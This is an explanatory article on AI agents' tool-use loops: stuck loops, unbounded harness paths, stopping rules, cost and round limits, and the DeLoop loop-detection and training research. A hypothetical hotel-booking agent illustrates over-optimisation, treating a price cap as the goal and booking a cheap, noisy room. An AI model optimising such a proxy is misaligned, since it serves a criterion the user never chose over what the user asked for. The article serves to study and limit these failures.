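# Loops and over-optimisation in AI agents that plan, act and observe, and the limits used to contain them

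## How an agent plans, acts and observes

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. With access to a search engine, a code interpreter or a booking service, it can look something up, read the answer and choose its next step accordingly. It can also change things outside the conversation: edit a file, send a message, reserve a room. People used the word "agent" loosely for years. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on one line: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

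The loop in that definition is how an agent normally works. It becomes a problem when the agent repeats it without learning anything, keeps searching after the search has stopped producing useful results, or works hard at something the user never wanted. Developers set limits against these failures, from a counter in the program to an agreement with the user about what the agent may decide alone. Because of how the loop runs, no single limit covers all three failures.

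### The agent cycle

An agent has two working parts. One is the model, which produces text. The other is the harness, an ordinary program around the model that executes tool calls, keeps the history and decides whether another round starts. A tool call is a request by the model to run a particular tool with particular arguments; the model cannot run anything itself. The simplest design fits in a few lines:

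```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, user's request]

repeat:
    output = model(history)
    append output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                    # the final answer
    observation = run(output.tool_call)
    append observation to history
```

In each round of the agent cycle, the model reads the history and outputs either a final answer or a tool call. If it outputs a call, the harness runs it and adds the result (the observation) to the history, which the model reads at the start of the next round. The model writes any plan as text before its tool call, so planning is not a separate step in the cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software.

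Suppose a user asks an agent to book a quiet hotel near a meeting for three nights, at no more than £200 a night. The harness offers three tools: one searches for hotels by area, date and price, one fetches the details and guest reviews of a single hotel, and one makes a booking. A run is one attempt at a task, from the user's request to the agent's last step, and a good run here could take five rounds. In round one the agent searches and finds twelve hotels. In round two it reads the reviews of the nearest, where guests complain about a nightclub next door. In round three it checks another, eight minutes' walk from the meeting at £185 a night, where guests praise the quiet back rooms. In round four it books three nights for £555 and receives a confirmation number. In round five it makes no tool call and writes to the user instead. The model chose each step after reading the last observation,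 rather than following a sequence set in advance.

The run ended because the model wrote a message without a tool call in it. The pseudocode above has no other exit condition, so the loop stops only when the model's output meets that one. If the model had made another search call in round four, the harness would have run it, and would have kept going for as long as the model made more calls. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states that without limits the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own, which suits a well-defined task but can take a long time on a request like "improve this codebase".

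Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found the pattern in the code of a real project, Bisheng. One function keeps calling the model as long as its reply has the status "tool_calls". Each web search makes the history longer, and the loop has no cap on calls, rounds or time. This is an unbounded path, a route through the harness that can call models or tools repeatedly with no effective limit. It may do no harm for months, since models usually do stop.

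Harnesses in practice tend to have more ways to end a run. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) lists four for OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. A run ends when the model answers without a tool call, when it calls a special completion tool, when the harness has tried three times to nudge it past an error, or when the number of rounds reaches a safety limit. The first two still depend on the model's output. If items remain on the agent's to-do list, the harness can also delay the ending and prompt the model to continue. This guards against stopping too early, though presumably it can also prolong a run that should end.

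Later rounds require more reading than early ones because the model rereads the history each time. If every round adds $k$ tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the model reads about $k\,n(n+1)/2$ tokens over $n$ rounds. At 1,000 tokens a round, doubling the rounds from twenty to forty nearly quadruples the reading, from 210,000 tokens to 820,000. According to Bolin, the data Codex sends grows quadratically, but caching brings the computation back to roughly linear growth, provided each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. *As Expected?* (2026) notes that an agent that takes one action per model call needs a new phase of reasoning for every action. Caching does not remove this extra computation. The history must also fit into the model's input, so when it nears the limit, many harnesses use context compression, which replaces older parts of the history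 with a summary.

Anthropic counts one round as a "turn", whereas Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of twenty turns could therefore allow far more tool calls under Bolin's definition than under Anthropic's.

### ReAct, planners and sub-agents

The design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model outputs both actions and thoughts. An action goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought is free text that doesn't affect the environment but stays in the history and can influence later actions. For questions about Wikipedia, the agent could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer, so from the beginning the model itself decided when to end the run.

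Yao and colleagues stopped a run after seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several articles, and after five on FEVER, a fact-checking set. They then fell back on answers from reasoning without tools. To support these limits, they reported that among runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA had taken seven steps and only 1.33% on FEVER had taken five. They also noticed agents that repeated their previous thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

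How much the thoughts contribute is disputed. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, though, ReAct scored slightly below plain reasoning without tools, 27.4% against 29.4%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success in tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task. If that is right, it weakens the case for interleaved thoughts but not for the cycle of action and observation, because an agent still has to look up facts such as tonight's room rates, however well it reasons.

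A ReAct agent decides one step at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts this as a strength, because the agent can change direction after any observation, and a weakness, because it is short-sighted and can get stuck. The usual alternative adds a separate planner, often running on the same model, that splits a goal into steps and orders them. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a planner that breaks the task into subtasks and a ReAct-style agent that carries out each one, optionally with the plan and summaries of earlier subtasks in its prompt. For the hotel, the subtasks might be to find candidates, compare them and book one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) argues that this saves money because most of the costly reasoning happens once, at the start, and execution can then be faster and cheaper. The weakness of this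 approach is that the plan can stop matching the situation. If the first subtask finds no hotel under £200, there is nothing to compare, and the system has to plan again or fail.

A plan fixes the number of subtasks but not the number of rounds in each, so it does not by itself determine when the agent stops. The web agent in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) gets a single plan at the start and then up to 30 actions for the whole task. If it were allowed 30 actions for each of three subtasks, the total would be 90, and a harness that allowed four new plans after the first would raise it to 450. Limits on nested loops multiply, which is easy to overlook when each limit is small.

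An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent that runs its own loop. In Anthropic's Research system, a lead agent coordinates several sub-agents working in parallel. In OpenDev, each sub-agent starts with a fresh history and returns a summary, so the main agent has much less to read but does not see how the sub-agent spent its rounds. Bui reports that an early sub-agent for exploring code, whose instructions lacked clear stop conditions, read the same files repeatedly, and that adding explicit stop conditions and an instruction against re-reading fixed this.

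### Three ways to get the hotel wrong

In one bad run, the agent helping the user who wants a quiet room searches for hotels near the meeting, gets twelve results, and searches again with the same dates and area. It gets the same twelve. Perhaps it rephrases "quiet" as "peaceful" and gets them once more. This is a stuck loop, a stretch of a run in which the agent repeats steps without gaining information or moving the task forward. The sign of a stuck loop is that the observations add nothing, even if the wording of the calls varies a little.

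In another run the agent finds the £185 hotel in round three but does not book it. It tries the next neighbourhood, then a second booking site, then hotels that opened this year. Every observation is new, so a check for repetition would not detect a problem, yet none of the new hotels would please the user noticeably more. Meanwhile the bill for the model grows and the room may sell out. The problem is the stopping rule, which is whatever decides that the agent has searched or worked enough. According to a summary by ZenML, a company that makes tools for machine-learning teams, Anthropic's engineers watched their research agents step by step, and one of the first problems they noticed was that agents carried on after they had sufficient results. It can be hard to decide when results are sufficient. If the only hotel found so far had mixed reviews, for example, one more search would be sensible.

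The last bad run is short and tidy. The agent searches once, sorts by price, and books a room at £95 above a bar, forty minutes from the meeting by bus. It repeated nothing and it did not dawdle. It solved the wrong problem. Write $p(h)$ for the nightly price of hotel $h$, and $u(h)$ for how well the hotel suits the user in quiet and closeness. The user asked for

$$\max_h \; u(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(h) \le 200,$$

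and the agent worked on

$$\min_h \; p(h).$$

The user set price as a condition, and hotels at £95 and £185 both meet it. The agent treated a lower price as the goal instead. It used price as a proxy criterion, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants. The result is over-optimisation, which means pushing a criterion past the point where doing so serves the user, or pushing one the user never cared about. Price may reasonably break a tie, since most people would take the cheaper of two equally quiet, equally close hotels, but it should not outrank the things the user asked for.

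The difference between a cap and a goal already appears in ReAct, whose test environments included WebShop, a simulated shopping site. One instruction might ask for a nightstand with drawers, a nickel finish and a price below 140 dollars. A purchase counted as a success if the product met every requirement. The price limit was a cap, so a nightstand at 139 dollars did as well as one at 60. An agent that bought the cheapest nightstand failed if the finish was wrong.

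### What can be limited

Hou and colleagues name maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits as bounds that developers place on the cycle. Sorted by what they count, and with one more that matters as soon as an agent can buy things, the quantities are these:

| Quantity | In the good hotel run | What a limit on it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Five | One round can contain several tool calls |
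| Calls per tool | One search, two look-ups, one booking | Long reasoning between calls |
| Tokens | Everything the model reads and writes | Slow tools, expensive purchases |
| Time | From the request to the final message | Many calls in quick succession |
| Cost of running the agent | The charge for the model's tokens | The hotel bill |
| Money spent for the user | £555 | Any number of free searches |

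Limiting calls separately for each tool is useful because the effects of an unnecessary call vary widely between tools. A tenth search wastes a little money, but a second hotel booking leaves the user with two rooms.

The last two rows are easy to confuse because both are sums of money. In *Budgets*, a tutorial for Anthropic's service for hosting agents, Avilla (2026) set a ten-cent cap on an agent that researches a market. The platform paused the run at twelve cents because it checks spending between requests to the model, so the request that exceeded the cap finished first. The cap counts only the price of tokens, including those used by sub-agents, so a tool call that books a £2,000 suite may use no more of it than one that books a hostel bed.

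Avilla's cap is a budget ceiling: a limit that the harness or tool enforces whatever the model decides. A visible budget is a statement to the model of what it may spend and has left, and by itself it enforces nothing. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a feature of the second kind. The server inserts a running countdown of tokens into the conversation so that the model can pace itself and finish in good order, and the documentation describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting cuts off the output of any single request that grows too long. In the pseudocode the two sit on different lines:

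```
for round = 1 to 20:                                    # budget ceiling
    append "Rounds left: " + (21 - round) to history    # visible budget
    output = model(history)
    ...                                                 # as before
return "stopped: round limit reached"
```

Without the countdown, the agent still stops after twenty rounds, but it may be in the middle of a comparison and have nothing to show the user. If the countdown stays but the first line goes back to an endless loop, the countdown can drop below zero while the agent keeps running.

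At first, the user's "at most £200 a night" is only a sentence in the history and serves as a visible budget for the user's money. It becomes a ceiling when the booking tool rejects any room that costs more. The £95 room above the bar is within the limit in both cases.

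## Why agents repeat steps that tell them nothing new

An agent that runs the same hotel search twice and gets the same twelve hotels has wasted a round. To find out how often this happens and why, researchers need a rule that a program can apply to thousands of runs. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict rule that counts a step as a looping action if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets back an observation it already has.

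Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation it returns. A function $\kappa$ tidies each call so that spacing and the order of arguments make no difference. The pair $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$ is the signature of the step. The rule gives a looping action the value $s_t = 1$ and any other step the value $s_t = 0$, so that

$$s_t = 1 \iff x_t \in \{x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\}.$$

A run loops if $s_t = 1$ for at least one step, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop. The observations have to match byte for byte. Since the rule compares each step with every earlier one, it also detects an agent that alternates between two calls. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) reports a similar problem in a test where language models steered several agents across a map: 77% of failures came from agents that oscillated in one area.

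Chen and colleagues take their main example from a real run in which an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One of its tools finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent called `FindUnvisitedOnlineServer(start_row=3, start_col=0)` and received `3,0`. After some useful work elsewhere, it made the same call twice more and received `3,0` both times. These two repeated calls are looping actions. The search could only return the same server because the agent had not yet marked it as visited, which it did later in the run by calling `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)`.

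The agents in this experiment looped even though the harness stopped every run after 30 rounds. This fault is in the model's behaviour, whereas Hou and colleagues look for unbounded paths in the harness.

Others had noticed the behaviour earlier but defined it more loosely. In *AgentBench* (2023), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 27 models in eight environments and sorted the ways a run could end into five types. One of these, "Task Limit Exceeded", covers runs that used up their rounds and runs that repeated themselves for many turns. Chen and colleagues summarise *AgentBench* as finding that agents exceed the limit mainly because they repeat earlier content. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists step repetition as a failure mode. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST has 14 failure modes and is based on more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks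 for building multi-agent systems. MAST requires someone to judge whether a repetition was unnecessary, while the DeLoop rule does not, which makes the rule easy to apply but also rather blunt.

### How often agents loop, and whether it makes them fail

Chen and colleagues took most of their measurements on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through many tool calls. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 300 of these tasks. With its full history available, the model looped in 29.0% of runs. They then switched on context compression. Whenever the history grew past 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced the rest with a summary that the same model wrote. The loop rate rose to 57.3%, and to 64.7% when the threshold was 2,048 tokens.

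Those thresholds are very low. Agents in ordinary use would usually compress much later, so the size of the increase may differ in practice. Looping also increased with compression in some stronger models. Chen and colleagues ran three of Google's Gemini models with and without compression and compared the same tasks in both settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of those tasks without compression and 61.9% with it. Llama-3.1-8B, however, looped about as often with the full history (44.0% of runs) as with compression (43.7%), so some models loop often even without compression.

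Under compression, Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 looping actions on average and took 10.5 more actions than its loop-free runs. Looping runs also failed more often for all six Qwen3 and Gemini models in the comparison. On average, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of loop-free runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48% of looping runs and 12% of loop-free runs failed.

Harder tasks could produce both loops and failure, so the link between them doesn't show that loops cause failure. A hard task takes more steps, which gives the agent more chances to repeat one, and the agent is more likely to fail it anyway. Chen and colleagues computed odds ratios for failure with the full history, dividing the odds of failure in tasks where a pattern appears by the odds in tasks where it does not. The ratio was 1.62 for exact loops and 2.00 for repeated calls that returned something new, so the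 repeats that brought new information were more strongly associated with failure. I would expect this if long, difficult tasks produced both kinds of repeat, but not if wasted steps were the main cause of failure.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports a similar result for step repetition, MAST's looser category, which appeared in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. This suggests that some repetition is a normal part of exploring. A better test is to remove the loops and see whether the agent solves more tasks. Chen and colleagues also did this, and whether it helped depended on the model.

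### Why the model makes the same call again

The best-supported cause is that the agent loses the record of a step it has already taken. Chen and colleagues took 300 points from runs in which compression had already happened and built two versions of the history at each, one with the most recent completed call and its observation and one without them. They sampled the model's next action eight times from each version. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Only the record differed between the two versions, so this is causal evidence, unlike the failure rates.

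The wording of the record matters much less than its presence. At 150 points where the agent had looped, deleting the record raised the repeat rate from 15.3% to 43.3%, while replacing it with a one-line statement of the call and its result raised it only to 17.6%. So a summary could in principle protect against loops, as long as it mentions what the agent has already done.

Agents often repeat a call even when the record of it is still in their context. In 25.2% of runs with compressed history, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. That is close to the 29.0% of runs that loop with the full history. In a further 32.1% of compressed runs, the agent repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. Compression therefore seems to add loops to an existing tendency. Summaries designed to list past actions helped little. Agents that used them still looped in 52.0%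 to 62.7% of runs, and the highest rate came from a ledger of actions already tried.

This may seem to clash with the 3.3%, but small chances add up. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of twelve steps, and the steps were independent, it would loop in about a third of its runs:

$$1 - (1 - 0.033)^{12} \approx 0.33.$$

The real chance of repeating a call varies. At points where the agent went on to loop, it repeated the call in 4.9% of samples taken right after the call had run, and in 16.5% of samples taken after more history had accumulated.

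Some observations give the model little reason to change its next step. In the server run, `3,0` was a correct answer, but it did not indicate that the search would keep returning that server until the agent marked it. Error messages can be even less informative. If a hotel's booking tool returns only "request failed", the agent cannot tell whether the dates, the card or the connection caused the failure, so trying again is reasonable at first but not by the fifth time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reviewed annotated failures from other agent tests and found cases in which the agent recognised that a step had failed but blamed the wrong cause, which misdirected its later plans. Unclear errors are a plausible cause of loops, but neither Sinha, Arun and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured how many loops start with one.

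An agent can also repeat itself because nothing signals that it has finished. MAST has a separate category for this, which *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as a failure to recognise when the conditions for ending are met, leading to unnecessary loops. How often this happens is hard to estimate from MAST because its frequencies differ between revisions, and *Maat* (2026) omits them for that reason. The developer Alan West gives an example from a client's project in *How to Stop Your LLM Agent From Looping Itself Into Oblivion*. His agent fetched a web page, decided that it did not have enough information, and fetched the same page again, because "enough" had no definition that the page could satisfy.

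CodeGym offers some indirect evidence of this. After the training described below, Qwen3-8B answered within four steps on average on 164 of the 300 tasks. On those tasks, the trained and untrained models both solved 30.1% of their runs, but the trained model averaged 2.7 steps and the untrained model 13.0. So on more than half the tasks, about ten extra steps per run did not raise the success rate, because the agent either could already have answered or was never going to get the answer right.

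### Imitating its own earlier output

A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and an agent's history is mostly text that the model produced. If that text contains mistakes, the likely continuation may contain more of them. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they built a task simple enough to isolate it. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. In every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn.

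Sinha and colleagues then inserted false totals into the history at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model became, so length alone was not the problem. Larger models coped better with a long but correct history, but this self-conditioning affected even models with more than 200 billion parameters. It did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

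This evidence concerns wrong sums rather than repeated tool calls, so it supports the explanation of loops only by analogy. To look for more direct evidence, Sinha and colleagues read the annotated failures from three agent tests. They estimate that 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resemble self-conditioning. The figures are rough because they searched for descriptions of agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed, and such a description doesn't establish why the agent repeated them.

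Shortening the history can prevent a model from copying its earlier mistakes, but it can also remove the only evidence that the model made them. On running totals, models lasted longer when the harness kept only the latest turns. That task requires only the previous total and the next word, while an agent on CodeGym needs to know what it has already tried. When Chen and colleagues cut off old history at 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-8B looped in 65.3% of runs, more than with summaries.

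Training can make repetition worse over time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned the most. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models this way on simple games and found a pattern they call the Echo Trap. The models reasoned in varied ways early in training, but their reasoning later shrank to a few fixed phrases, and in several of the games performance then collapsed. In one game, the spread of rewards between attempts at the same task fell sharply at training step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. This repetition occurs across many training attempts rather than as repeated calls within one run, but it shows that rewarding success can strengthen a habit of repeating whatever worked before.

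### Falling entropy as a warning

If repetition builds up gradually, a harness might be able to detect it before the loop begins. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for such a sign in agents that work through a computer's command line. They measured the entropy of the agent's actions. For a set of possible actions with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, entropy is

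$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and close to zero when it is almost certain of one. Duan and colleagues found that entropy drifted away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before an agent began to loop. Their detector compares the agent's recent actions with actions from runs that did not loop, and raises a warning if a statistical test shows a difference.

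Adaptive temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, lowered the loop rate of Klear-8B-SFT from 26.7% to 22.9% and that of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B from 13.7% to 8.2%. But randomness alone doesn't seem to be enough. In the CodeGym experiments, a fixed temperature of 0.7 raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 63.3%.

The second intervention, summarising the history, also reduced loops, to 24.5% and 9.6%. This appears to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that summaries increase loops. The difference may depend on what the summary replaces. Duan and colleagues summarised histories that were heading towards a loop, where a summary could remove a repetitive pattern. A summary made because a token limit has been reached is more likely to remove records that the agent still needs. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

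Low entropy is an ambiguous sign, because a competent agent is also sure of its next step. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, found that falling entropy went together with high-quality tool calls. Conversely, Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *RAGEN-2*, describe models whose entropy stayed stable while their reasoning followed fixed templates that had little to do with the input. A drop in entropy might justify examining a run more closely, but it hardly justifies ending it.

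### Training a model on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the model instead of its history. Its starting point is that many loops end by themselves, so the run already contains both a bad action and a better one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the agent, with compression, on a set of training tasks, and flag every looping action with the rule above.
2. For each looping action $a_t$, find the first later action, $a_{t'}$, that is neither a looping action nor the same call again. In the notation above, $t'$ is the earliest step after $t$ with $s_{t'} = 0$ and $\kappa(a_{t'}) \neq \kappa(a_t)$. If the run ends before such an action occurs, discard the case.
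3. Train the model to prefer $a_{t'}$ to $a_t$, given the history as it stood just before the looping action.

In the server run, the rejected action is the repeated search and the preferred one is `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)`. The method requires no correct answers or human labels. Failed runs can also supply good pairs, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs used for Qwen3-8B came from them.

The third step uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs without first building a separate model to score them. Call the history $x$, the preferred action $y^+$ and the rejected action $y^-$. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to action $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. Training minimises

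$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.05. Each fraction compares an action's probability now with its probability before training. At the start both fractions equal 1, the bracket is zero, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss falls as the preferred action gains on the rejected one.

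The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so the model can lower it by making the looping action much rarer, even if the better action doesn't become more common. In the training logs, the average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1. The preferred action still matters as a contrast to the looping one. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a random action from the same history, the loop rate fell only to 41.9%.

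| Model and setting on CodeGym | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, compressed | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, compressed, after training | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |
| Qwen3-32B, full history | 26.0% | 46.7% | 12.97 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38.5% | 37.7% | 13.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed, after training | 12.9% | 44.8% | 8.82 |

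For the 8B model, training removed almost nine in ten of the looping runs and about two thirds of the steps, but success rose by only 0.8 percentage points, or roughly two tasks in 300. Its loops mostly wasted money, and removing them didn't fix whatever made it fail. The 32B model, by contrast, recovered 7.1 of the 9.0 points it had lost to compression, which suggests that loops had prevented it from finishing tasks it could otherwise do. The training may also have improved other behaviour, so the reduction in loops may not explain the whole recovery.

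There is a less flattering way to read the fall in loops. An agent that stops sooner has fewer chances to repeat itself, and one that did nothing at all would never loop. Chen and colleagues express this as a bound. Suppose that, whatever the agent does after compression, each action has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat, because the compressed history can't distinguish new actions from old ones. If the agent makes at most $\varepsilon$ looping actions per task on average, then the expected number $\mathbb{E}[W]$ of working actions it takes after compression satisfies

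$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent could take only half an action per task on average. It can loop less without taking fewer actions only if it gets better at recognising what it has already done.

At 250 points where the untrained model had looped, training reduced the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%. The model did not choose the recorded better action any more often, but it ended the task far more often, with calls to `Done()` rising from 3.6% to 24.0%. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent gave up early, taking only 1.60 steps per task and solving 19.3% of tasks. Under the standard settings, shorter runs explain only part of the reduction in looping. Among runs of six to ten steps, the loop rate still fell from 33.2% to 13.1%, and at steps five to nine the share of looping actions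 fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

Results elsewhere were mixed. Runs with fewer loops reliably used fewer resources, but they did not reliably perform better. A version trained on additional pairs from other environments raised success on CodeGym to 30.3%, with a loop rate of 10.1%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, it cut the loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% at the same accuracy. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the share of runs with loops fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but success also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

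### Refusing the repeated call

A developer who can't retrain the model could have the harness block repeated calls. Chen and colleagues tested a harness that does this. When the agent repeats a call, the harness returns the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again.

How well the blocker works depends on whether refused calls count as loops. If they do, its loop rate is 46.7%, against 57.3% without it. If only calls that ran count, the rate is 5.7%, slightly better than the trained model's 6.1%. The lower rate covers only calls that reached the tools, so it is a poor measure of the model's behaviour. In 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already run, compared with 69.8% without the blocker and 13.6% after training. This count is broader than the loop rate because it includes repeats that would have returned something new.

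The model has to generate a call before the harness can refuse it, so the blocker barely reduced the model's work. Runs took 14.71 steps instead of 15.00 and used slightly more tokens, 24.9 thousand against 23.9 thousand, while success stayed at about 25%. The warning evidently didn't lead the model to try something else, which fits the finding that it often fails to use records in its own context.

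Blocking is still worthwhile when the repeated call itself causes harm. If an agent tries to book the same room twice with the same details, the user cares much more about whether the second booking goes through than about the tokens spent on the attempt. The two remedies also work together. With both in place, only 1.3% of tasks contained a repeated call that ran, and the agent solved 27.7% of all tasks, although that figure comes from a single run of the test.

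### Where the definition fails

An exact rule misses any repeat that differs in form. When the hotel agent rephrased "quiet" as "peaceful", its search counted as a new call under this rule, although the results were the same. Sinha and colleagues quote a WebShop failure described as "an endless loop of query reformulation", which the DeLoop rule might not flag. An exact rule can also miss a loop when the observation changes trivially, such as when a search page prints the current time and no two results match exactly. Some harnesses therefore use broader detectors. The one documented in Docs.rs' *Module loop_detect* also checks for rephrased commands and for identical outputs from different commands.

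A broader rule would catch more loops, but it would also flag a lot of useful work. Chen and colleagues counted near-duplicates, defined as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, or with different arguments and an identical result. When agents had the full history, near-duplicates appeared in 75.7% of tasks, and tasks that contained them were less likely to fail (odds ratio 0.68). Agents often find what they need by changing a query slightly. Compression hardly affected how many tasks contained near-duplicates, but it nearly quadrupled exact loops as a share of all actions. This is a fair reason to use the exact rule to study compression, but the rule doesn't capture all wasted effort. For example, it misses an agent that keeps finding new hotels it doesn't need.

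The rule also counts some sensible repeats as loops. Suppose a hotel has to confirm a reservation by hand, and the agent checks the status every few minutes. It reads "pending" four times and then "confirmed". By the DeLoop definition, the second, third and fourth checks are looping actions, since the call and the observation are the same each time. But each of those checks told the agent that the reservation was still pending, which it had no other way to learn. CodeGym's tasks come from static coding problems, so presumably waiting never changes anything there and this problem doesn't occur.

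This problem would arise if an agent trained or blocked by this rule handled bookings. Blocking would be more dangerous, because the blocker would return the old "pending" however often the agent asked, and the agent would never learn that the room was confirmed. Training has a milder effect, making the model less willing to check again even when checking would help. Chen and colleagues looked at points where an earlier repeat of a call had returned something different, so that trying again was reasonable. The untrained model tried again in 51.7% of samples, and the trained model in 36.1%. Repeats that returned something new fell from 10.6% of all steps to 5.8%. The trained model still distinguished these situations from loops, where it repeated the call in only 8.3% of samples.

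## When to stop searching and comparing

When an agent keeps finding new hotels, whether it should keep searching depends on how much another search is likely to add and what it would cost. Economists studied this problem long before language models existed and know the best answer under certain assumptions.

### Weitzman's rule

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher called Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each box holds a reward, and she pays a fee to open it. She knows the fee and the probability of each possible reward, but not which reward is inside. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. For the hotel agent, opening a box means finding one more hotel and reading its reviews.

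Take the simplest case, in which all boxes are alike and open at once. Let $c$ be the cost of opening one, $x$ the unknown reward inside and $y$ the best reward so far. Opening one more box improves on $y$ only if $x$ is larger, so the expected gain is the average of $\max(x-y,\,0)$. This gain shrinks as $y$ grows, because a good find is hard to beat. At some value $z$, which Weitzman calls the reservation price, it exactly equals the cost:

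$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x - z,\, 0)] = c.$$

Pandora should keep searching while her best find is below $z$ and stop once it is above. Comparing the cost and gain of opening one more box gives the best policy overall, so she doesn't need to plan a long sequence of searches.

If the boxes differ, each has its own reservation price. Pandora opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops when her best find exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. Only the upper end of a box's reward distribution affects its reservation price, since she can ignore a bad result. It may therefore be best to open a risky box first, even if its average reward is poor.

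Now suppose that hotels score anywhere from 0 to 100 for how well they suit the user, with every score equally likely. Each search reveals one hotel and costs the equivalent of 2 points. The chance that a hotel beats $z$ is $(100-z)/100$, and one that does beats it by $(100-z)/2$ on average. Multiplying the two and setting the result equal to the cost gives

$$\frac{(100-z)^2}{200} = c, \qquad z = 100 - \sqrt{200c} = 80.$$

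One hotel in five scores above 80, so the agent searches five times on average and loses 10 points doing so. The hotel it accepts scores 90 on average, so the net value is 80. This equals $z$ because the supply of hotels is unlimited.

An agent that deducts no points for searching has $c = 0$ and therefore $z = 100$. No hotel scores above 100, so the agent never stops. Each step of its reasoning is correct given $c = 0$, and its only mistake is using that value. An agent that holds out for a score of 98 needs 50 searches on average, a deduction of 100 points, and the hotel it finds scores 99 on average. Its expected net value is −1, slightly worse for the user than not searching at all.

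### Good enough

A threshold can be set without a calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon doubted that people make such calculations in any complex choice, and proposed that they instead sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In his example, a person selling a house has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that reaches that price. Simon later called this satisficing.

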